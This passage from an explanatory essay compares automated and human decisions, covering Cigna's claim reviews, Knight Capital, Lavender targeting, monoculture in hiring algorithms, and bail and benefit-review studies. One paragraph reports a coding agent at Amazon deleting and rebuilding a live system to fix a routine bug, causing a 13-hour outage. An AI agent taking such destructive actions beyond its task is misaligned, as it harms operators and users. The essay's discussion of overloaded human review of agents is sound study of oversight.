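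He also dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six patients lost their remaining claims too, since Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not processed their bills. One of the three was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whom the case is named after.

Cigna and the patients suing it still disagree about basic facts. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. The patients' lawyers called the doctors' role "superficial rubber-stamping".

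By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Cigna's doctors could have taken longer, because the patients had already been treated. In automated share trading, orders go out too quickly for anyone to read them first. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost over $460 million on such orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, traced the cause in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

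Knight's software split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the stock exchanges. It still contained a function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That function originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, a signal meant for the new code started the old function on that server, and it kept sending orders after the customer's order had been filled.

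In 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Senior staff saw a huge position building up soon after the opening, but the monitoring program sent no alerts, did not display the firm's limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. One account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which caused the old function to start there too.

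People did have time to catch the mistake earlier. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A second technician could also have checked the installation in the days before, but Knight did not require this. Once trading began, only an automatic control could have acted quickly enough, such as one that compared the orders leaving the software with those entering it. The SEC (2013) announced in *SEC Charges Knight Capital With Violations of Market Access Rule* that Knight would pay a $12 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

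### Twenty seconds for a military target

Knight could at least sell the shares it had bought by mistake, but no one can undo an air strike that killed the wrong person, even by ending the programme ten days later.

In *Lavender* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham drew on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers to describe how Israel's military chose targets early in the war in Gaza. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. After officers checked a sample of several hundred and found that the system was right about 90% of the time, the military allowed them to rely on its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure that it was a man, and approved dozens a day. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, the system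 had wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described its systems as tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules. Neither account included records of how long officers spent on each target, which could help settle the disagreement.

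Even if the officer's account is accurate, a lack of time may not explain why his reviews were short. Reviewing fifty targets at 20 seconds each takes less than 17 minutes. Other duties may have left him little time, but commanders may also have pressed for more targets, or he may have trusted the system too much, a form of automation bias. A shorter list would help only if he lacked time.

### Approving what AI agents do

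An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a step, carries it out using other software, looks at the result and plans the next step. Its operator can require it to stop for approval before certain actions. If ten agents each ask one person for approval every two minutes, she receives 300 requests an hour. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can handle only 12 of them in that time, and to keep up she would have to answer one every 12 seconds.

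*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of agents can fail. According to the report, agents do especially well at programming because computers can check the results and errors show up quickly. Legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. Agents that draft legal documents could therefore overwhelm their reviewers at a much lower volume than agents that write code, although passing a test does not prove that code does what its users need.

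*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) drew on a literature review and interviews with 14 specialists in security and AI safety. It found that people review agents' work less critically as the agents prove useful, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This is expert opinion, and the study did not time any approvals. But if it is right, review capacity shrinks as the number of decisions grows, and an operator who could keep up in the first month may fall behind by the sixth.

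Some agent failures come from a single action rather than a high volume of them. Bollinger and colleagues also describe how, in December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt a live system to fix a routine bug, causing a 13-hour outage. A request for approval before the deletion could have prevented this. But an operator who has to approve hundreds of harmless steps may well approve the dangerous one without checking it. Operators can reduce that risk by letting agents take easily reversible steps on their own and requiring approval only for actions such as deleting data or spending money.

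### When speed helps

Delay also does harm when the right decision is urgent. Suppose a bank's software estimates a 20% chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Blocking it at once would save $500 if the payment is fraudulent and cause an honest customer about $20 worth of trouble if it is not. On average, blocking prevents 0.2 × $500 = $100 of loss and causes 0.8 × $20 = $16 of harm, so the bank should block the payment first and check with the customer afterwards. But if the customer is abroad and has no other way to pay for a hotel, a wrongful block might do her $300 worth of harm. The average harm is then 0.8 × $300 = $240, so the bank should let the payment through or contact her first. A quick way for customers to confirm a payment makes instant blocking easier to justify, because it reduces the harm from a wrongful block.

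The same reasoning applies to emergencies. A car's automatic brake has to act before the driver could approve it, and an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a crash. Knight Capital needed a similarly automatic, fast decision to halt trading when its orders got out of hand. A mistaken ten-minute halt would have cost the firm some business, but far less than the $460 million it lost. The later discussion of system-level oversight covers such circuit breakers, along with rate limits.

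Speed is also valuable in clear cases, such as most claims for Dutch child benefit. Doctors got their money sooner when PxDx approved claims automatically, and few people objected to those approvals. An organisation can let software approve the clear cases and give people enough time to examine possible refusals. Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, uses AI to screen requests for certain treatments but leaves refusals to clinicians.

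Automatic approval lets through some claims that a careful reviewer would have refused, and taxpayers or other members of the health plan pay for them. Carefully reviewing each refusal also costs money. If each review took a few hundred dollars of staff time, Cigna could have spent more checking van Terheyden's claim than the $350 it would have paid for his blood test.

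## Scale: one rule applied to every case

An organisation can avoid much of the cost of careful review by writing one rule and letting software apply it to every case. This also stops officials from deciding differently on the same facts, as they often do. But if the rule contains a mistake, the software repeats it in every case the mistake affects.

### Noise and bias

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein compare judgement to target shooting. A team is biased if its shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter all around it. Their 2021 book *Noise* describes an insurance company where underwriters separately set premiums for the same five invented customers. The premiums typically differed by 55%, about five times what most people at the company had expected. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman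 told Nesterak that he was most impressed by how little people knew about the noise. Organisations easily overlook it because they seldom give two people the same case.

Bias and noise contribute to error in the same way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread. Suppose a claimant is entitled to $500 a month in rent support, and five officials would award her $400, $450, $500, $550 and $600. Their average is correct, so their bias is zero. Their mean squared error is 5,000, and their noise is the square root of that, about $71. Software that always awards her $440 has no noise, a bias of $60 and a mean squared error of 3,600. The software is more accurate than the officials by mean squared error, although it never awards her the correct $500.

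The comparison changes if the same person's claim is assessed many times. If a randomly chosen official assesses it each month, the errors partly cancel out, and after a year she has typically received about $245 too much or too little, whereas the software would leave her $720 short. But if the strictest official assesses it every month, she loses $1,200, so she benefits from noise only if her official changes from time to time.

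Language models are less consistent than software with fixed rules, which gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested how language models chose between two options when only the surface wording of a text changed. Informal filler words changed about 12% of one Llama model's decisions and about 2% of a GPT model's. Newer and larger models tended to be more stable.

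A language model can also reproduce the inconsistency of the experts it replaces. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) compared how experts and models assessed people's level of functioning and their need for long-term care. People with lower functioning ratings should have been granted care more often, but the study found no significant link for either the experts or the models. Among the experts, physicians and psychologists rated functioning similarly, yet the psychologists more often concluded that a person needed support. The two professions seem to have understood the phrase "basic life needs" differently. A single rule would give the phrase one meaning, but if that meaning were wrong, the error would apply to everyone.

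### When errors come together

Mean squared error measures how large errors are, but not whether they happen together. Suppose an agency decides n cases and has a probability p of getting each one wrong. It can expect np errors, whether or not the errors are connected. The variance of that number, which is the square of its standard deviation, does depend on the connection:

Var = n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

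Here ρ (rho) is the average correlation between the errors in any two cases. It is 0 if an error in one case has no connection with errors in others, and 1 if all the cases go right or wrong together. The part in square brackets accounts for correlated errors, and without it the formula gives the variance for independent errors. Each case can go wrong together with n − 1 others, so even a weak correlation matters when n is large.

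With 100,000 cases and a 1% error rate, the agency can expect 1,000 errors at every level of correlation:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Standard deviation of the number of errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 316 |
| 0.01 | 995 |
| 0.1 | 3,147 |
| 1 | 9,950 |

If the errors are independent, the agency will almost always make between 900 and 1,100 of them. If an error in one case means an error in every case, it has a 99% chance of making no errors and a 1% chance of making 100,000.

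Most faults lie between these extremes, because they affect people who have something in common, as Robodebt's income averaging affected people with irregular earnings. Suppose the 100,000 claimants fall into 100 groups of 1,000, and the rule has a separate 1% chance of being wrong for each group. The average correlation is then about 0.01. The agency has a 37% chance of making no errors, but a 26% chance of making at least 2,000.

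If every wrong refusal does the same harm however many others there are, correlation does not change the average harm. But each one often does more harm when there are many. A tribunal that can hear 2,000 appeals a year can handle 1,000 wrong refusals every year, but 100,000 in one year would leave many people waiting for decades.

### One person, many refusals

When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, which is called algorithmic monoculture, one person can also get the same wrong answer wherever she applies. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) describes the common worry that an applicant could be "locked out of the market" because a shared algorithm happens to rate her application poorly.

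To measure whether failures fall on the same people, *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes dividing the share of people who fail with every decision-maker by the share that independent decisions would produce. For example, if three employers each reject half of their applicants independently, 12.5% of people will get three rejections. If 25% actually do, the ratio is 2. In the paper's experiments, models trained on the same data failed the same people more often. Building different models from one shared base model had mixed effects, which depended on how the researchers adapted it. A high ratio does not prove that anyone made a mistake. The paper gives the example of law firms, which can all justifiably reject someone who has not passed the bar exam.

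### Four million job applications

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people already doing the job from random profiles in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of applicants. Positions drew about 2,400 applications each, so recruiters probably never considered most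 of the applicants who were not recommended.

Most people applied only once. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) received no recommendation. Among those who applied to four, 10% received none. If four models had each rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, only about 3% would have been rejected by all four. In a more careful comparison using each position's own rejection rate, the researchers also found more people rejected from every position they applied to than independent decisions would produce.

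The researchers then had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants on models for jobs they had never applied for, which gave results for 939 people and 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each person. Since no one applies for 495 jobs, they drew jobs at random from those that overlapping groups of applicants had applied for. It took at least 25 applications to bring the share of people with no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

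Employers' use of identical models explains little of this. Different employers shared 42 models, but few people applied to two employers that used the same one. More often, different models scored the same person's game results, which pymetrics kept and reused for 330 days. If someone played badly because of a headache, that result would therefore have counted in their other applications for most of a year.

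For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that data, complete rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies decided independently. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and competent employers would often reject the same weak candidates even without a shared algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell how much of the extra rejection was justified because they had no separate measure of applicants' quality.

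### What the average hid about race

The pymetrics data also showed racial gaps that were less visible when the researchers pooled all the jobs. American regulators compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. If the ratio is below four-fifths and the gap is statistically significant, they may investigate, although the gap alone does not prove illegal discrimination. Across all jobs, the models passed the four-fifths test, recommending 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants.

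But the test applies to individual jobs. Among positions with enough data, Bommasani and colleagues found that 10.6% failed it for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Because popular positions were among them, about 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% from Asian applicants went to positions that failed the test for their group. If those positions had recommended every group at the same rate as the group selected most often, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have received a recommendation. The true numbers are probably higher, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race. Pymetrics said it tried to remove bias from each model, and the games did not contain obvious clues to race, such as a name.

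All these figures concern recommendations. The researchers do not know whom the employers hired, how much weight recruiters gave the scores, or whether the models picked good workers. The data also come from one company's games and end in 2022, so they cannot show how today's résumé-reading language models behave.

### Language models that fail alike

Employers that use different language models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the overlap, since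 some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

The same researchers had 20 language models rate 60 résumés for a range of jobs and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, 75% would have got none, because all the firms would have interviewed the same people.

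More recent tests also found strong correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the same 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. The variance formula implies that averaging n equally good forecasts whose errors have correlation ρ reduces random error only as much as averaging n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1.

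A majority vote does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it by making the same mistake. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 leading models in one test failed on the same 3.3% of questions. This was far more than the researchers had predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, so checking models two at a time can understate the risk that all of them fail at once.

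Shared errors can also fall more heavily on some groups. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten open models a job advertisement and two invented candidates, and asked which one to interview. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose her less than half the time. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had chosen by coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded.

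Most of this increase seems to have come from better judgement. After post-training, the models paid more attention to skills, degrees and past jobs, and therefore agreed more often about which candidate was stronger. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older candidates. After post-training, they excluded 20.1% of candidates over 40 and 14.5% of younger ones. Across combinations of age, race and sex, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Bone and colleagues used fairly small models and short profiles instead of full résumés, so the rates in real hiring could differ.

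### Does monoculture leave more people without work?

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that one employer's arbitrary rejection does not necessarily wrong an applicant, who can try elsewhere. But when many employers use the same algorithm, an arbitrary feature of it can shut a person out of a whole field of work. They object to this even if the excluded people do not share a race, sex or other social group. In later work, Creel suggested that firms could add some randomness to their screening, so that different people get through at different firms.

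Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of people left without work depends on the number of jobs. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs, each at a different firm. If every firm uses the same ranking, the firms hire down the list until only the ten lowest-ranked people are left. If the firms use 90 different rankings, ten people are still left, but they may be different people and need not be at the bottom of anyone's list. Someone whom every firm ranks second could go without a job because each firm had a different favourite.

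They also doubt that monoculture makes a whole racial or other group more likely to be excluded. A shared algorithm with an extreme bias could exclude everyone in the group, whereas some of 90 different algorithms might not share that bias. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared ranking cannot exclude the whole group, while different rankings still could by chance.

Kim and colleagues simulated a market of this kind, with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. Thirty people found work whether the firms used one model or many. They got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the top candidates received several offers and could choose. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find work when firms shared a model, but seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random. A shared ranking can therefore help people who have little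 time to apply for jobs.

The pymetrics results do not refute Hedden and Raghavan, because an applicant without a recommendation may have left room for someone else. But even if the number of unemployed people stays the same, they can suffer more when the same people are unemployed every year. Hedden and Raghavan respond that any decent algorithm will consider new qualifications and recent work, so its ranking should change. That response is less convincing for a system like pymetrics, which reused the same game results for 330 days.

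### What firms fail to learn

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously a different objection, that firms sharing one algorithm may collectively know less about the candidates. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that this can make hiring worse even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own recruiter.

For example, suppose two firms take turns in random order, each hiring one person from a pool of one strong and two weak candidates. Each firm's own recruiter ranks the strong candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The shared algorithm is better, ranking that candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%.

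- If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates. One of them gets the strong candidate 60% + 20% = 80% of the time.
- If both use their own recruiters, the first firm gets her 50% of the time. If it misses her, the second recruiter prefers her to the remaining weak candidate 62.5% of the time. The total is 50% + (50% × 62.5%) = 81.25%.

When both firms use the algorithm, the second only moves down the same list, without the fresh opinion a second recruiter would add. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. If the rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the strong candidate 40% of the time by using it too and 37.5% of the time with its own recruiter. Both firms therefore adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had.

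The loss here is small, and Hedden and Raghavan give reasons to expect it to stay small. Human recruiters make correlated errors too, for example by overrating attractive people and underrating those with foreign accents. A firm can also profit by looking for good candidates whom the shared algorithm misses. Finally, one algorithm could combine all the different assessments. In their simulations, such an algorithm picked better candidates than separate algorithms did, and separate algorithms did better than an ordinary shared one. But combining the opinions of thousands of hiring managers would require asking each of them about every candidate, which would remove most of the reason for using software.

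Sharing information can also stop people from correcting an early mistake. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform scroll past a good candidate's profile, the platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing her profile to others, so nobody finds out that she is good. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, in a simple model with two options, separate groups are more likely to discover the better option in the long run than a single group that shares everything it learns. Platforms can reduce this problem by sometimes showing candidates whose quality is uncertain, and many already do.

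### Where places are not fixed

Hedden and Raghavan's reply about exclusion depends on a fixed number of places, on each person taking only one, and on organisations going down their lists until the places are full. Hiring and admission to a college with a set number of seats roughly fit these conditions.

Everyone who meets the conditions for a benefit is entitled to it, so refusing one eligible claimant does not create a place for another. If a national rule wrongly excludes 1,000 people, 1,000 more people go without support. Unlike a rejected job applicant, who can try another firm, they cannot apply to a different agency. A fraud check raises the same problem, because wrongly suspending one person's payments does not protect anyone else's.

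Credit is harder to classify. Hedden and Raghavan treat its supply as roughly fixed because lenders have limited money to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. This is reasonable if lenders compete to lend all they have. But a bank may refuse everyone whose estimated risk is above a cutoff and put the leftover money into government bonds. If all banks use the same risk score and a similar cutoff, a mistake that pushes a person's score above the cutoff leaves her without a loan and does not help another borrower. Lenders with different scores would give her more chances, although some would also lend to people who cannot repay.

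Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. Many decisions in these fields also do not involve a fixed number of places. If hospitals share software that overlooks a certain kind of tumour, a patient who seeks a second opinion may get the same wrong answer, and her missed diagnosis does not help anyone else.

### One fault, one repair

A shared rule also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. For example, if the rule mishandles a certain kind of payslip, one complaint can reveal the problem. Staff can then search the records for every similar case, change the rule and pay everyone what they are owed. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is also easier to trace when one algorithm produces all the rankings.

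Researchers in the pymetrics study could find out how 939 people would have done with 495 models because the company could run the models again. Nobody could ask 495 hiring managers to assess the same 939 people and expect them to judge as they would have at the time. Researchers can also test a model before anyone uses it, for example by changing only a candidate's graduation date, as Bone and colleagues did.

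These advantages depend on an organisation keeping the records it needs and being willing to act on a fault. The Australian government was slow to act on the faults in Robodebt. The advantages also depend on auditors looking at the right level of detail. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's guidance appears to let auditors pool a vendor's data from many employers. A pooled audit of pymetrics would have missed the positions that failed the four-fifths test.

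## Whether the decisions are more accurate than human ones

An organisation choosing between officials and a shared rule also needs to know which makes fewer mistakes. Researchers began comparing professionals with formulas in the 1920s, before electronic computers existed. The formulas usually did at least as well as the professionals.

### Judgement against formula

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, a professional weighs the facts in her head. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods on questions such as whether a student would get good grades or a prisoner would break parole. The statistical method did at least as well in all but one of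 them.

In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues published a larger comparison, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 136 studies in medicine, psychology and related fields. In each study, professionals and a formula had predicted the same outcome. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the professionals were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 65. The gap remained even when the professionals were more experienced.

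A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, and its weights come from recorded outcomes, whereas a professional often never learns what happened to the people she assessed. The formulas' 10% gain in accuracy is modest, and nearly half of the studies found the two about equally accurate, but an equally accurate formula is still the better choice if it costs less.

The professionals did relatively worse when they had information from an interview. An interview can provide information that no form records, but it also creates a first impression, which the professionals may have trusted too much. The eight studies in which they were more accurate than the formula are more encouraging for people who work close to a case. Grove and Meehl attributed these results partly to chance and partly to the professionals having had more data than the formula.

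### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone sensible would ignore the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none of the several hundred people in the original data had one.

A benefits office's records might lack a fact that would change the decision. For example, an employer might report a worker's wages to the tax office and then go bankrupt before paying them. The record would show income she never received, and a caseworker could find this out with one phone call.

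Such facts hardly affect average accuracy. If one claim in 500 contains a broken leg, a system that gets all of these claims wrong loses only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. An official who notices them helps those claimants a lot but raises average accuracy only slightly. She also has to tell a broken leg from a fact that merely looks important. For example, the Dutch head of department who saw a student arrive by car probably thought he had found a decisive fact.

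### Bail in New York

The best-known modern comparison concerns bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can wait for trial at home. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, published in 2018, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues used records of 758,027 such decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013. On part of the data, they trained a model made of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict whether they would fail to appear in court.

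Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that if the model had chosen whom to jail, crime (here mainly missed court dates) could have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Or the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The model could have achieved these gains while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the New York judges' errors. They often released high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor, and they treated low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. The stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions, and it did better than the judges. It applied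 their general approach the same way every time, so some of the judges' errors probably came from inconsistency.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a judge jails a defendant whom a model would have released, nobody knows whether the defendant would have skipped court. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the decisions that researchers want to evaluate also determine which outcomes they can observe. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for testing a new system come from the arrangement it is supposed to improve. Banks face the same difficulty because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

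The model can look better than it is if researchers assume that a jailed defendant would have behaved like a released one of the same age with the same charge and record. The judge may have jailed him because of something the data leave out, such as a gang tattoo, and he may have been riskier than his record suggests.

Kleinberg and colleagues took advantage of the fact that New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore saw similar defendants. An invented example shows how this helps:

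- A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court.
- A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 of them miss court.
- The model starts with the 90 people whom the lenient judge released and jails the 10 with the highest predicted risk. According to the court's records, 5 of those 10 missed court, so 9 of the remaining 80 did.

The stricter judge and the model each release 80 people, but the model's group misses three fewer court dates. All 90 outcomes are on record, so the comparison requires no guesswork. However, the method can only show what happens if the model jails more people than the lenient judges did. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions about how risky they were.

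Judges may also have aims that the model does not include. A judge passing sentence considers punishment and deterrence as well as future crime, so her decision alone does not show how likely she thinks future crime is. The researchers chose to study bail decisions partly because the law gives judges much less to consider in them.

Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the New York data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges wanted. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Letting a model decide the cases where those mistakes occurred improved the results. Whether it should decide every case depended on how bad one considered jailing people compared with letting them miss court.

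### A newer test in Wisconsin

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to software. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed the trial's first 1,891 cases. The software, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), gave each defendant a points score based on age, charges and criminal history. A formula then turned the score into a recommendation either to release the defendant on a promise to return or to require cash bail. In 943 cases, about half the total and chosen at random, the judge did not see the recommendation. These cases show how the judge and the PSA would each have decided alone.

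| | PSA would release | PSA would require cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released | 510 | 195 |
| Judge required cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The PSA was harsher than the judge, recommending cash bail for 344 people, while the judge required it for 238. In 195 cases, only the PSA recommended bail, so the researchers could see what the person did after release. In another 89, only the judge required bail. The researchers could not see what these people would have done if released on a simple promise to return, so they calculated the best and worst possible results for the PSA.

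Across that whole range, the PSA would have required bail from more people who did not need it than the judge did. The researchers found no significant difference between the PSA and the judge in how many people would have been wrongly released. They also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, which also recommended more needless bail than the judge required. That result is weak evidence about current models, or about how any model would do with the whole case file.

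The Wisconsin and New York results can both be right. The New York model learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, whereas the PSA is a simple score designed for use in many places. Dane County's recommendations also depended on how much risk local officials were willing to accept, so some of the harshness may have come from a low tolerance for risk rather than poor predictions. The trial covered only one county, whose judge may have been unusually good.

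Bail scores are not very accurate. In a review of six of them that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, the studies' results ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given one defendant who later got into trouble and one who did not, a tool with a result of 0.64 scores the first higher 64% of the time.

Laboratory studies have also produced mixed results. Volunteers who see the same few facts as the software sometimes predict reoffending as well as it does and sometimes do worse. In one of the studies where they matched the software, the researchers told them after each answer whether they were right. Judges seldom find out so quickly. The volunteers were also given the relevant facts, whereas a judge has to pick them out of police reports and victims' statements.

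### What language models can read

The bail systems used a short list of recorded facts. A language model can also read a claimant's letter, a caseworker's notes and a scanned payslip, so it can use facts that nobody has entered into a database. It could take into account the situation of the worker with the bankrupt employer if she explained it in a letter. But if she left it out because she did not know it mattered, the model would have the same false record of her wages as any older system.

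*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) examines errors in SNAP, the American food-benefits programme, and distinguishes those that are visible in a case file from those that are not. A language model could find a mistake by comparing a payslip with the wages that a caseworker typed in, but it could not find income from a job that the applicant never mentioned if nothing in the file hinted at it. An older kind of risk model has a small advantage with such omissions, because it can learn from past cases which households are more likely to have left something out, although it cannot tell what. The study simulated the cost of different checks, assuming that AI would detect 80% of the errors visible in a file. It did not test a language model, so it provides no evidence about how many errors a real system would find.

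In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a working system on debt cases in Los Angeles. If someone sued over a debt does not respond, the company suing can ask for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in these cases respond. The court's lawyers review up to 30,000 requests a year, spending about four minutes on each to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The court should have refused 4% outright and awarded less money in 10%, while 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first.

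The researchers built an assistant using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. It read case files that averaged 55 pages, recommended whether each legal requirement was satisfied, and quoted the evidence. They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them access to the assistant. All the students had up to ten minutes per case. The researchers compared 204 case reviews from each group. On average, students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement, a relative gain of 6.0%, and 12.8 seconds faster, a 25.9% reduction in time.

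The assistant alone was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements in the study, averaging about 93% against their 88%. Its biggest lead, nine percentage points, was on whether the company had proved the date of the last payment and sued within the time limit, which requires searching through many pages. The students were new to this work, but they had a checklist and more than twice the court lawyers' usual time. The students also rejected some seriously defective cases, whereas the court had approved all 92 requests in one random sample, including six with defects that should have led to refusal.

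Every document in these files came from the company or its suppliers, so even a perfect reading of a file might not reveal that the defendant had already paid or that the company was suing the wrong person.

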